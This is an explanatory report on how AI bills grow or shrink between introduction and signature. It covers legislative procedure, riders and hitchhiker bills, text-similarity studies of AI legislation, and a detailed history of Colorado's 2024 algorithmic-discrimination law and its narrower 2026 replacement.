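# How AI bills about specific harms grow or shrink during drafting, and what happens to catastrophic-risk provisions

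## How a bill's scope changes between introduction and signature

Many bills about artificial intelligence (AI) start from one specific injury, such as a hiring program that screens out older applicants or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. That injury is the bill's harm framing, meaning the reason for passing it that appears in its title, its findings and its sponsors' statements. Legislators then rewrite the text, often several times, and the resulting law may cover more than the original injury or much less. This happens in US states, Congress, the European Union and the United Kingdom, though their procedures differ significantly.

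Changes to a bill's text matter particularly for catastrophic-risk provisions, which are rules aimed at AI contributing to mass death or very large damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. These rules mostly bind frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using the most computing power. A legislator who wants such a rule can propose it as a separate bill or add it to a bill about children or discrimination that already has support. Adding it to another bill might help it become law, but it might also give opponents an obvious provision to cut, or cause the whole bill to fail. Finding out which happens requires knowing where a bill's text can change and how to measure the change.

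### Where the text changes

US states follow roughly the same legislative process as Congress. In Congress, a member introduces a bill and the chamber refers it to a committee, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, so the chair chooses which ones to take up. Members then propose amendments and vote on them at a meeting called a markup. An amendment can change a few words or replace the whole text, in which case it is called a substitute. Committees in Congress often combine all the changes they have agreed on into one substitute, so two versions with the same bill number may have little wording in common.

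The bill next goes to the floor, where House leaders tightly control amendments. Most bills pass the House under a procedure that bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For the others, a special rule usually lists the amendments that members may offer. Senators have far more freedom to amend, but ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 of 100 votes, which gives a determined minority some influence over its contents. The two chambers must then agree on identical wording. Usually the second chamber accepts the first one's text. Otherwise, they exchange revised versions or appoint a conference committee with members from both to write a compromise.

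The British Parliament has a similar exchange between the Commons and the Lords, known as ping-pong, but the government has a lot of control throughout. Most successful amendments are the government's own, according to *How are bills amended by parliament?*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Some of these are concessions to critics. Ministers also occasionally back an amendment from a backbencher (a member who holds no government post), so the name on an amendment is weak evidence of who brought about the change.

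In the EU, the European Commission drafts a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, representing the member states' governments, each settle a position on it. Negotiators from all three then agree on a common text in informal closed-door meetings called trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 of these meetings in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, though 118 of the term's 415 legislative files needed none. The negotiators work from a four-column table that shows each institution's position and the compromise so far. Members of the Parliament can amend the deal afterwards, but any change reopens talks with the Council, and they usually don't make one. A provision dropped in a trilogue therefore has little chance of coming back.

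A US president or governor can veto a bill. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and rarely succeeds, so the threat of a veto can be enough to change a bill. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, a study of the veto-threatened bills that passed between 1985 and 2016, found that threats kept out about half of the provisions they targeted. Comparable provisions that no president had threatened were kept out far less often. Governors and state legislatures may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect a governor's threats to have less effect.

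In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by Reinvent Albany, a group that monitors the state's government, describes amendments that range from fixing a wrong section number to gutting the original. The negotiations are private, the agreement is informal and has no legal force, and the original text is the law until the governor signs the second bill. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, went through this process. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), by the government-relations firm MultiState, recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless California's law replaced the entire text. The compromise changed the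 bill the legislature had first passed, adopting much of California's wording but keeping several of New York's own provisions.

A legislature can repeal or amend a law after enacting it, or delay the date it takes effect. A delay is easy to miss when comparing texts because the law's coverage stays the same, even though nobody has to comply yet. Congress can also override state laws on a subject, which is called preemption.

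### Vehicles, and what legislators can attach to them

Legislators often attach their proposal to a bill that is likely to pass, known as a vehicle. The Congressional Research Service notes that congressional procedure allows one chamber to take up the other's bill and replace the original text with its own, which in some circumstances can be on a different topic.

*The Single-Subject Rule* (Briffault 2019) separates two practices that courts sometimes blur. A rider is a provision that could not pass alone and is attached to a more popular bill. Logrolling combines several proposals, none of which has a majority, so that their supporters together form one. A package bill, which joins rules on several distinct harms, can involve either. A sponsor can drop a rider without losing the vote if the host bill would have passed anyway, but dropping one part of a logroll may lose the majority. By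 this logic, a frontier-AI rule attached to a popular child-safety bill is fairly easy to drop unless it brings supporters the bill needs.

Attaching a provision to a bill that is likely to pass doesn't guarantee that the provision will survive intact. Congress has long attached riders to spending bills to force policies on reluctant presidents. In *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*, Hassell and Kernell (2016) traced hundreds of these riders, with and without veto threats, from 1985 through 2008 and found that the threats moved the final legislation closer to what the president wanted.

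Several rules limit what members can add to a bill. The US House has had a germaneness rule since 1789, and the current wording, given in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*, bars amendments on a "subject different from that under consideration". The majority can waive the rule for a particular bill. The Senate usually has no such requirement until it has voted to limit debate, so a senator can offer a frontier-AI amendment to an unrelated bill. At Westminster an amendment must be "in scope". UK Parliament's *Scope and amendments* explains scope as what the bill is about, and members may propose a new topic if it is reasonably close to the existing content. This test of relevance is narrower than the ordinary sense of a bill's scope, which is everything the bill covers.

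Forty-three US state constitutions have some version of a single-subject rule. Colorado's has been in force since 1876 and also requires a bill's title to express its subject clearly, as Pelegrin notes in *Single Subject Requirement Prevents a Multitude of Evils*. In theory, such a rule should stop a legislature from combining children's safety and catastrophic risk in one bill, but courts have struggled to define "subject" because nearly any two topics fit under a broad enough heading, and nearly any topic can be divided into narrower ones. Briffault lists "public safety" and "operations of state government" among the subjects that state courts have accepted. Missouri's highest court allowed one law to both fund emergency medical services and restrict the financing of development in flood plains, reasoning that less building there would mean fewer emergencies.

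Most courts defer to the legislature on whether a bill meets the single-subject rule. By 1990, Maryland's courts had found two violations in 139 years. But findings of violations have risen in recent decades, and the results are hard to predict. Alaska's supreme court accepted a broad law on civil lawsuits as one subject, while Ohio's and Oklahoma's rejected similar laws. In a state with deferential courts, a bill titled "artificial intelligence" would probably survive with both child-safety and frontier rules in it, but the title "chatbots and minors" would leave much less room. A drafter's early choice of title can therefore determine how much the bill can grow.

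### Five dimensions of scope

A bill can become broader or narrower in at least five ways: the harms it addresses, the AI systems it covers, the parties it regulates, the duties it imposes, and how it is enforced. Whether a company or person is regulated often depends on a size threshold or a carve-out (an exception for a named party or subject). A duty might be as light as posting a notice or as heavy as a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. Enforcement covers who can act against a violation and what penalties follow.

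Existing measures tend to focus on how extensively a document discusses a risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 AI-related laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on their coverage of each of 24 kinds of risk. Good coverage required clear and specific references with at least several sentences of description. This method is sensible for mapping a thousand documents but would be a poor way to follow one bill, because an amendment that added a page about biological weapons and deleted every penalty could raise the score.

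Suppose a state senator introduces a bill to protect minors from companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to sustain a personal relationship with the user through conversation. A committee replaces the bill with a substitute, floor amendments change it again, and the governor signs this third version. Each mark in the table compares a version with the one before it.

| Dimension | As introduced | Committee substitute | As signed |
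|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Encouraging self-harm in minors | Wider: adds sexual content and catastrophic risk | Unchanged |
| AI systems | Companion chatbots | Wider: adds the most computationally expensive models | Unchanged |
| Regulated parties | Every company offering a companion chatbot | Wider: adds frontier developers | Narrower: exempts chatbot companies with under a million users |
| Duties | Duty of care toward minors | Wider: frontier developers must publish safety plans and pay for yearly outside audits | Narrower: an on-screen warning replaces the duty of care, and the audits go |
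| Enforcement | Fines by the attorney general; families can sue | Narrower: families can no longer sue | Unchanged |

The signed law is broader than the bill the senator introduced in some ways and much narrower in others. It lists three harms instead of one and covers a class of AI model that the first draft left out. But it drops the duty of care and the right of an injured child's parents to sue. Even a single dimension of scope can both grow and shrink between the first version and the last. Here, the law regulates frontier developers, which the original bill did not, but no longer covers small chatbot companies.

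The example also shows the difference between removal and weakening, which people often confuse. Removal means deleting a provision from a bill, while weakening means keeping it with lighter duties, less coverage or smaller penalties. The catastrophic-risk provision is weaker in the signed version because frontier developers still have to publish plans, but nobody outside has to check them. If the floor amendments had struck the plans as well, the provision would have been removed, and the bill would no longer have covered frontier models or their developers. Someone who counts the audit requirement as a separate provision will record a removal, while someone who counts the whole catastrophic-risk section as one provision will record a weakening. Either choice is defensible, but mixing them would make any tally of what survives meaningless.

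### What drafting records can establish

Legislative records can show what changed in a bill and between which dates. For Connecticut's SB 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lists successive texts, analyses by legislative staff, cost estimates, votes in three committees and roll calls in both chambers. Such records can also show when a title is misleading, as with this "online safety" bill, whose statement of purpose covers AI companions, automated hiring decisions and internal processes at frontier developers. A statement of purpose can become outdated as members amend the bill, so only the final act is a safe guide to the law.

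Vote counts can also mislead. *CA SB53* (2025), LegiScan's bill-tracking page, shows that California's senators approved SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025. Members had already amended the bill three times, and they amended it four more times before the Senate accepted the final version by 29 to 8. The unanimous vote is not evidence of support for the law, because the senators were voting on a different text. A vote on a package bill also covers everything in it, so it cannot show how many members wanted the catastrophic-risk provision and how many put up with it.

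It is much harder to establish why a bill changed than how it changed. Suppose a committee deletes a frontier-AI rule a week after technology companies testify against it. The companies may have persuaded the members, or perhaps the governor's staff had privately objected, the attorney general had asked for something cheaper to enforce, or the sponsor had included the rule to trade it away later. Most of the conversations that would settle this are private. New York's chapter-amendment talks are closed, and the EU's General Court has criticized the lack of detailed and uniform minutes from trilogues. The Institute for Government notes that uncontroversial changes in Britain usually pass without a recorded vote.

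A sponsor who expects a veto may leave a strong provision out of the first draft. Counting only the provisions removed later misses these cases, so it probably understates how much opposition shapes a bill.

If a provision disappears after a public veto threat that named it, that is about the strongest evidence a single bill's history can give that the threat caused the removal. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* improves on this by comparing threatened provisions with similar unthreatened ones, which gives some idea of what would have happened without the threat. However, presidents choose what to threaten, and they may choose provisions that were already likely to be removed. The nearest equivalent for AI bills is a comparison of similar bills in two states, one with a catastrophic-risk provision and one without, but the states will also differ in other ways.

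## What studies of many bills show about added and dropped provisions

A single bill's history rarely shows why a provision disappeared, and it can't show how often provisions disappear. Researchers have studied the wider pattern through theories of political conflict, some dating from the 1950s, and through newer studies that use software to trace text across thousands of bills. Most of this work is about Congress and predates AI legislation, so it gives reasonable expectations for AI bills but little direct evidence about them.

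### Why an added harm might help or hurt a bill

Adding a harm to a bill changes who cares about the bill. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) argued that a change in who takes part in a fight can decide the outcome. ("Scope" here means the number of people in a fight, not what a bill covers.) If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, the fight changes no matter what Harry does, and every later arrival changes it again. So the winning side should keep newcomers out, and the losing side should invite them in.

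Suppose parents' groups are close to passing a child-safety bill over the objections of a few chatbot companies. Adding a section on frontier developers brings in the largest AI companies and their lobbyists, along with groups that worry about catastrophic risk. The parents' groups had a majority for the original bill, but nobody knows whether the expanded bill has one. They would have much less to lose if the original bill had been stuck in committee.

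Schattschneider also thought that conflicts compete for attention and that the more intense ones displace the rest. On this view, a bigger, unrelated quarrel that distracts everyone threatens a cause more than its declared opponents do. A frontier-AI section could turn a debate about teenagers into one about whether AI might kill thousands of people. The address contains no data, and Schattschneider told the audience that a point of view of this kind can't be proved.

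In the early 1990s, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones began publishing on how new institutions become involved in an issue. They call the way people understand and discuss a policy its "image", and an institution with the power to decide on it a "venue". While an issue looks technical, a small group of specialists can control it. A new image attracts institutions that had ignored the issue, and policy can then change abruptly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes long periods of small adjustments interrupted by sudden, large changes. For a bill, the harm framing is the image, and adding a new harm may send the text to another committee. That committee might champion the bill, but its members also get a chance to delete provisions.

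Timing also matters. In work from the 1980s that is closely related to this theory, John Kingdon described "policy windows", the short periods when a recognized problem, a ready-made proposal and favorable politics coincide. A sponsor might attach a frontier AI rule to a child-safety bill because only the window for child safety is currently open.

Glen Krutz is more optimistic about large packages. In *Hitching a Ride* (2001), he argues that omnibus bills, which cover several policy areas at once, help Congress get around turf wars between committees and threats of a presidential veto. A 2002 review of the book puts them at roughly 25 percent of the major bills that Congress had considered in recent decades. But Hassell and Kernell's study of spending riders showed that a package that is sure to pass doesn't necessarily protect everything inside it.

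These accounts lead to different expectations for an AI bill that adds a section on catastrophic risk. If added harms bring supporters, the bill should gain sponsors and votes after the addition and lose some of them if the section is dropped. If added harms bring opponents, companies and officials who had ignored the bill should start objecting specifically to the new section soon after it is added. If the choice of bill matters most, the section should be more likely to survive in a bill that has to pass, such as a budget, than in one that legislators can do without. More than one of these can be true of the same bill, since the new section might win over five members and lose six.

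### Bills that become law inside other bills

Bills in Congress tend to get longer as they advance. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, found that the average bill more than doubled in length by the end of the process, excluding extreme cases. But length is a poor measure of scope, because a page of exemptions makes a bill longer and narrower. Knowing where the added text came from is more useful.

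Provisions added to a bill often came from another bill. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson counted the bills that became law inside other bills, which they call "hitchhikers", across two decades of lawmaking. About half of the bills that became law were hitchhikers, according to the researchers' summary on LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. Counting hitchhikers doubles the number of members with at least one successful bill. Sponsors of hitchhikers are much more likely than other successful sponsors to belong to the minority party or to hold no leadership post. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own, partly because the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House.

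The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, is 900 pages long, but the bill that became it started as seven pages on mortgage assistance for military personnel. In earlier work, Wilkerson and two other colleagues compared each section of the law with each section of every bill that failed in the same Congress, and found hundreds of matches. Some came from Republican bills, although no Republican voted for the Act. One of these provisions, on transparency in nursing homes, came from years of bipartisan committee work and finally passed as part of a law that most of the provision's Republican supporters presumably disliked.

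The matching works like plagiarism detection. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research group that scores members of Congress, has used one version of it since the 117th Congress (2021–2022) to give members credit for text that ends up in other people's laws. Its software breaks each text into every run of five consecutive words. If $A$ is the set of runs in the bill and $B$ the set in the law, their similarity is

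$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of runs the two texts share divided by the number of different runs in both together. A score of 1 means that the sets are identical.

This measure gives low scores to short bills that are absorbed into long laws. If a law with 200,000 different runs contained a 2,000-run bill word for word, the score would be only 0.01. The Center therefore adds other criteria, including one for bill length. Small edits are a more serious problem for studying how provisions are weakened. Changing a single "shall" to "may" can turn a duty into an option, but it alters at most five runs. Two 2,000-run texts that differ only in that word would score 1,995/2,005, or 99.5 percent. Text matching can find a provision that has moved to another bill, but it can barely detect that a provision has been weakened in place.

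The hitchhiker count is good evidence that a proposal can become law as part of another bill, but it doesn't show how often attaching a proposal works. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and around 300 become law. If hitchhikers roughly double that number, about 600 of the 10,000 proposals succeed, or 6 percent. The count includes only successes, so it omits a proposal that a committee attached in May and deleted in June. Testing whether attachment improves a bill's chances would also require the number of attachments that failed.

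It also covers only complete bills that passed within the same Congress. If Congress folded a child-safety bill into a larger law but left out the bill's frontier-AI section, the method would record either a complete success or nothing, depending on how much text has to match, and both would be wrong. *Crediting Invisible Work* (Eatough and Preece, 2025) adds amendments and cosponsorship to text reuse. But its purpose, like the Center's, is to work out which members deserve credit for laws, which doesn't require tracking the provisions that were dropped.

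Casas, Denny and Wilkerson suggest that hitchhikers do well partly because few people notice them, so members probably judge them more on their merits than on party advantage. A frontier-AI rule is unlikely to get this benefit, because it binds a few rich companies that read the bills. Provisions can also be removed after both chambers have approved them. Grossman (2006), in *Tricameral Legislating*, described conference committees that did this and also added provisions that neither chamber had approved. Congress then enacted the results almost without exception.

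Most states require each bill to cover a single subject, but Congress does not. The state legislatures that have passed most AI laws therefore probably enact provisions by adding them to other bills less often than the rate measured in Congress suggests.

### Counting AI bills

The largest text study of AI bills is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility. It covers 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions, 240 of them federal, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers used a topic model, which is software that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates each topic's share of a document. They then sorted the model's 12 topics by hand into seven clusters. They counted a bill toward a topic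 if the model estimated that topic's share of the bill at 25 percent or more, so one bill could be in several clusters.

| Cluster | State bills | Congressional bills |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 497 | 45 |
| AI task forces | 409 | 122 |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 288 | 31 |
| Education | 277 | 58 |
| Health | 170 | 19 |
| Law enforcement | 133 | 11 |
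| Social media safety | 96 | 10 |

Roughly 30 percent of the sample is about setting up task forces, so many of these bills would regulate nobody. By a crude measure, most AI bills stayed with one subject. The cluster sizes add up to 2,166, but only 1,759 bills met the 25 percent cutoff, so at most 407 bills, or 23 percent, can be in more than one cluster.

That doesn't mean package bills were rare, because a bill about both election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes joins two harms inside one cluster. Catastrophic risk has no cluster, and the model classified a Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems under consumer protection. The model also misclassified some bills. One of the bills it placed under education with the highest confidence is a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning a state agricultural-issues contest.

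The study's selection rules are a bigger obstacle to finding riders. Pham and colleagues left out around 89 budget and spending bills because these cover so many topics. Riders have the best chance in budget bills, though excluding them is sensible for mapping themes. New York enacted its 2025 safeguards for AI companions as part of the state budget, according to *Enacted AI Legislation*, a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. The same budget bill made AI-generated child sexual abuse material illegal. The researchers also trimmed 245 bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around their AI keywords, keeping 23 percent of the text on average. As a result, the software read the smallest share of the longest bills, which are the most likely to be packages.

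### Comparing bills with each other

Legislators often copy from one another. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) compared 500,000 state bills and found that sponsors with similar ideologies shared a lot of text. Pham and colleagues looked for copying from model bills, which organizations write for legislators to adapt. They used three models: one that the human-resources company Workday reportedly promoted, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). Their software split every text into sentences, ignored those under ten words, and scored each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more.

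The study found only 25 matches among the 1,804 bills. The clearest was Congress's AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which the ACLU had endorsed. It follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but omits the model's entire title on data security. The software made this omission obvious, and omissions of this kind matter for catastrophic-risk provisions. Journalists had found Workday's language in six state bills, including Connecticut's SB 2, but SB 2 fell below the study's threshold for a match. A match also doesn't establish who copied whom. Some of the bills resembling Workday's model date from 2023, and the researchers say these bills may have influenced the model rather than the reverse.

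The study also maps how a bill's definitions depend on each other, with an arrow from each defined term to every other term that its definition uses. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, a federal bill, has 60 defined terms. One of them, "covered data", is relied on by 26 of the other definitions. An amendment that narrowed its definition would reduce the scope of much of the bill without changing the wording of any duty or penalty.

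Definitions that refer to each other in a loop can be a warning sign. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law, defines a "consumer report" as coming from a "consumer reporting agency", and defines the agency as a business that furnishes consumer reports. Data brokers have used definitions like these to argue that they are not agencies and their products are not reports, and so escape some of the law's requirements. A loop in the definition of "frontier developer" could let an AI company escape requirements in the same way.

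### What one version per bill misses

Pham and colleagues analyzed only the most recent version of each bill. California's legislators amended SB 53 seven times, so a dataset built this way would include only one of at least eight versions. A bill that gained a catastrophic-risk section and later lost it would look the same in such a dataset as a bill that never had one.

Comparing the latest texts of bills that passed and bills that failed can mislead. A law's latest text reflects all the bargaining, while the latest text of a bill that died in committee is often the one its sponsor introduced. If the laws are narrower, it may be because narrow bills pass more easily or because legislators narrow broad bills before passing them. Comparing one version of each bill can't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters to sponsors, because a broad first draft would hurt a bill's chances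 in the first case but leave room to bargain in the second.

The sentence matching that exposed the missing title on data security would work just as well on two drafts of the same bill. Much of the obstacle to comparing drafts is clerical rather than technical. Legislatures mark changes inconsistently, and some use the same markings for edits to a bill and for the bill's edits to existing law. For now, someone has to line up the texts by hand. Pham and colleagues recommend that legislatures adopt version control, the software programmers use to record every change to a file.

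### Which AI bills became law

The Future of Privacy Forum's chart lists 28 enacted measures from 2023 to 2025, including one city ordinance and one federal law. Most are about a particular use of AI. Five deal with chatbots, five with transparency in generative AI and four with health. The "high-risk AI" category contains only Colorado's broad 2024 law on consequential decisions, which the state later retreated from. The "frontier models" category contains two laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

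Comparing Colorado's one law with the 319 bills in the consumer-protection cluster can't show that broad bills almost never pass, because the categories don't match well enough. The chart lists Illinois's law on AI in hiring under employment and Texas's fairly broad AI law under government use and liability. The chart is also incomplete. Its only entry for synthetic content is the federal Take It Down Act, though many states have their own deepfake laws. Its summaries also need checking against the statutes. The SB 53 summary puts the catastrophic-risk threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, but the law's figure is 50.

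The chart is more useful for showing how laws changed after they passed. In 2025 Utah narrowed its 2024 AI law so that companies must disclose their use of generative AI only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those involving medical or financial decisions. California extended its 2024 AI Transparency Act to large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but delayed the act's effective date.

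Both frontier laws passed as standalone bills. Going by the chart's summaries, none of the other 26 measures contains a catastrophic-risk provision. The closest is a Montana law that both limits the government's power to restrict AI and requires risk-management policies for AI that controls critical infrastructure. The chart does not show how many sponsors tried and failed to add a frontier rule to a bill on another subject. Connecticut's SB 5 did combine frontier rules with rules on AI companions, but not until 2026.

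## Discrimination bills: Colorado, Texas and Virginia

For about three weeks in spring 2024, Colorado's SB 24-205 contained duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, but the version Governor Jared Polis signed that May did not include those duties.

Colorado's bill was framed around algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using an AI system. Texas and Virginia took up bills with the same framing over the following year. All three bills would have set general rules for high-risk AI systems. Colorado's law defines these as systems that make, or help make, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Colorado passed its bill and replaced the law two years later, Texas enacted a much lighter law, and Virginia's governor vetoed the state's bill.

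### The argument for one law across sectors

Employers, landlords and lenders can all buy software that scores people, and software that learns from past decisions can give the same groups lower scores in each industry. A legislature could write a separate bill for each industry, but any industry without a bill would have no rules. A general law can also put duties on the company that built the software, which knows far more about its training data than the employer who bought it.

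Opponents reply that civil rights law already prohibits discrimination, whether a person or a program makes the decision. This is a good argument against creating new liability. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to disclose the programs they use, because a rejected job applicant can't challenge a score without knowing that it exists.

The objections about cost and vagueness are harder to answer. As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required deployers, the companies that use high-risk systems, to write an impact assessment covering each system's purpose, data, discrimination risks and safeguards. They had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. Businesses criticized these assessments and the law's broad risk-management duties, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

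The act covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. An AI tool that only summarizes résumés could arguably meet that test, even if a manager reads every résumé in full. But if the law covered only software that decides alone, an employer could escape it by having a manager approve every recommendation without looking.

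Colorado's act made some allowance for small companies, which have fewer people to do the paperwork. It required a risk-management program to be reasonable for the company's size, and it exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the programs and assessments if they met certain conditions. For example, a small company that trained its hiring software on its own records would lose the exemption.

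### Four weeks of drafting in Colorado

Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, with a design close to that of Connecticut's SB 2. The introduced text of *Senate Bill 24-205* regulated high-risk systems, general-purpose models and generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to:

- document how they trained and tested each model, along with its architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it);
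- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies building products on it;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a detailed summary of the content they trained it on.

Developers who released a model and its parameters under a free and open-source license were mostly exempt. Separate sections required developers to mark AI-generated images, audio and video as synthetic, and required deployers to tell consumers about such content.

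None of this was a catastrophic-risk provision. The bill had no threshold for deaths or damage, and it did not require developers to test for dangerous abilities or write a safety plan. It also had no threshold for training computation, so it did not single out frontier developers. The wording resembles the EU AI Act's basic rules for general-purpose models, but the draft had no equivalent of the Act's stricter rules for the models that pose the greatest risks. Colorado's history can therefore show what happened to duties that would have applied to frontier developers among others, but it is only indirect evidence about catastrophic-risk rules.

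On April 24, the Senate Judiciary Committee adopted a substitute, the *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), that broadened the bill in some ways. The introduced version covered only systems that a company had "specifically developed and marketed", or deliberately modified, for important decisions, while the substitute covered any system used for one. The substitute also required only that the system assist in the decision, rather than be a "key factor" in it. It gave people a right to appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible.

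The same substitute weakened the general-purpose duties. Developers no longer had to document a model's architecture and number of parameters, or disclose their key design choices and what they had designed the model to optimize for. It also removed the duty to tell consumers about synthetic content, though developers still had to mark it.

Eight days later, on May 2, the Senate amended *Senate Bill 24-205* to remove the general-purpose duties and the duty to mark synthetic content. The amended bill also added some chatbots to its list of exclusions. Technology that answers questions in ordinary language fell outside the high-risk category if its use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, unless somebody used it as a substantial factor in an important decision.

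The May 2 version also cut the list of covered decisions from ten areas to eight, dropping criminal justice and essential utilities. It added the exemption for small deployers and carve-outs for some banks, insurers, health-care providers and federal contractors. District attorneys lost the power to enforce the bill, leaving the attorney general as the only enforcer. But people who received an adverse decision gained a right to know the main reasons and to correct wrong data. The committee had limited the duty to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI to high-risk systems, and the May 2 version again applied it to any AI system intended to interact with consumers.

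Colorado's staff had not yet updated the official summary printed at the front of the May 2 text, so it still describes the general-purpose duties in detail. A note above the summary states that it applies to the bill as introduced, but a reader who skipped the note and read only the first few pages would conclude that the duties had survived and so misdate their removal.

The record doesn't show why senators removed the duties. The legislature's page for the bill, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists only one floor amendment adopted that day, L.003, and no roll call on it. The committee had sent the earlier version forward by only 3 votes to 2. The full Senate passed the amended bill the next day by 23 to 11, five votes more than a majority of the 35 senators. That result can't be compared with support for the earlier version, because the full Senate never voted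 on a bill that included the duties.

The House then made further changes and passed the bill by 41 to 22 on May 8. The Senate accepted the House's version the same day and passed it by 28 to 7, with five more votes in favor than on May 3. The whole process took four weeks. After May 2, legislators also narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination. The May 2 text covered uses of AI that materially increase the risk of unlawful treatment, while the signed act covers only uses that result in it.

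### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but with reservations. In a letter to legislators, he worried that the law would hold back Colorado's technology industry, asked them to revise it before its requirements took effect, and said he preferred a single federal approach to different rules in every state. He also objected that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He overstated this contrast, because US employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination since the 1970s, but he was right that the act required companies to look for discrimination that nobody intended.

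His position was a little like that of a New York governor who signs a bill in exchange for a chapter amendment, except that Colorado's legislators had not agreed on what the second bill would contain. An attempt to revise the law failed in the regular session of 2025. In a special session that August, legislators postponed the main duties from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Most of those duties would have started in July 2025 under the introduced bill and in October 2025 under the committee's substitute, so this was the third postponement since the first draft.

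In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on April 27 the court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement during the litigation. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phillip Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, and a Trump administration executive order challenging state AI laws had also complicated matters.

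The replacement, SB 26-189, moved even faster than the original. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that it appeared on May 1, passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and became law on May 14. The bill appeared four days after the court order, but the lawsuit may have affected its timing more than its content. Legislators had been working to revise the law since 2024, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* notes, and the June 30 start date would have put them under pressure even without the lawsuit.

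The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's challenge could delay it. As written, the act also repeals the old law on that date. The 2024 duties were therefore still law on June 30, but the state's only enforcer had promised not to enforce them.

### The 2024 and 2026 texts compared

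The table compares the 2024 act as signed with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Dimension | 2024 act | 2026 act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Algorithmic discrimination | Adverse outcomes, such as a refusal or a much worse price, whatever the cause; existing law deals with discrimination | Mixed |
| AI systems | AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, decisions in eight areas | Technology that computes with personal data and materially influences decisions in seven areas; legal services dropped | Mixed |
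| Regulated parties | Developers and deployers; lighter duties for some deployers with under 50 employees; carve-outs for some insurers, banks and health-care providers | Developers and deployers, with no employee threshold; carve-outs for most health-care uses, federally regulated medical devices and some insurers | Mixed |
| Duties | Reasonable care, risk-management programs, yearly impact assessments, public statements, reports to the attorney general, notices, reasons, correction and appeal | Documentation, record-keeping, notices, explanations, correction and human review | Much narrower |
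| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defense for companies that follow a recognized risk framework and find their own violations | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation first, until 2030 | Mixed |

The change in duties matters most. Suppose a landscaping company with 60 employees buys software to screen job applications. Under the 2024 act, the company would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination, run a risk-management program, assess the software every year and list it in a public statement. If the company discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

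Under the 2026 act, the company must tell applicants that it uses the software, and a prominent public notice is enough. It has 30 days to explain a rejection that the software materially influenced. The applicant can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, but only as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The 2024 standard for human review was technical feasibility, which gave companies less room to refuse because of cost.

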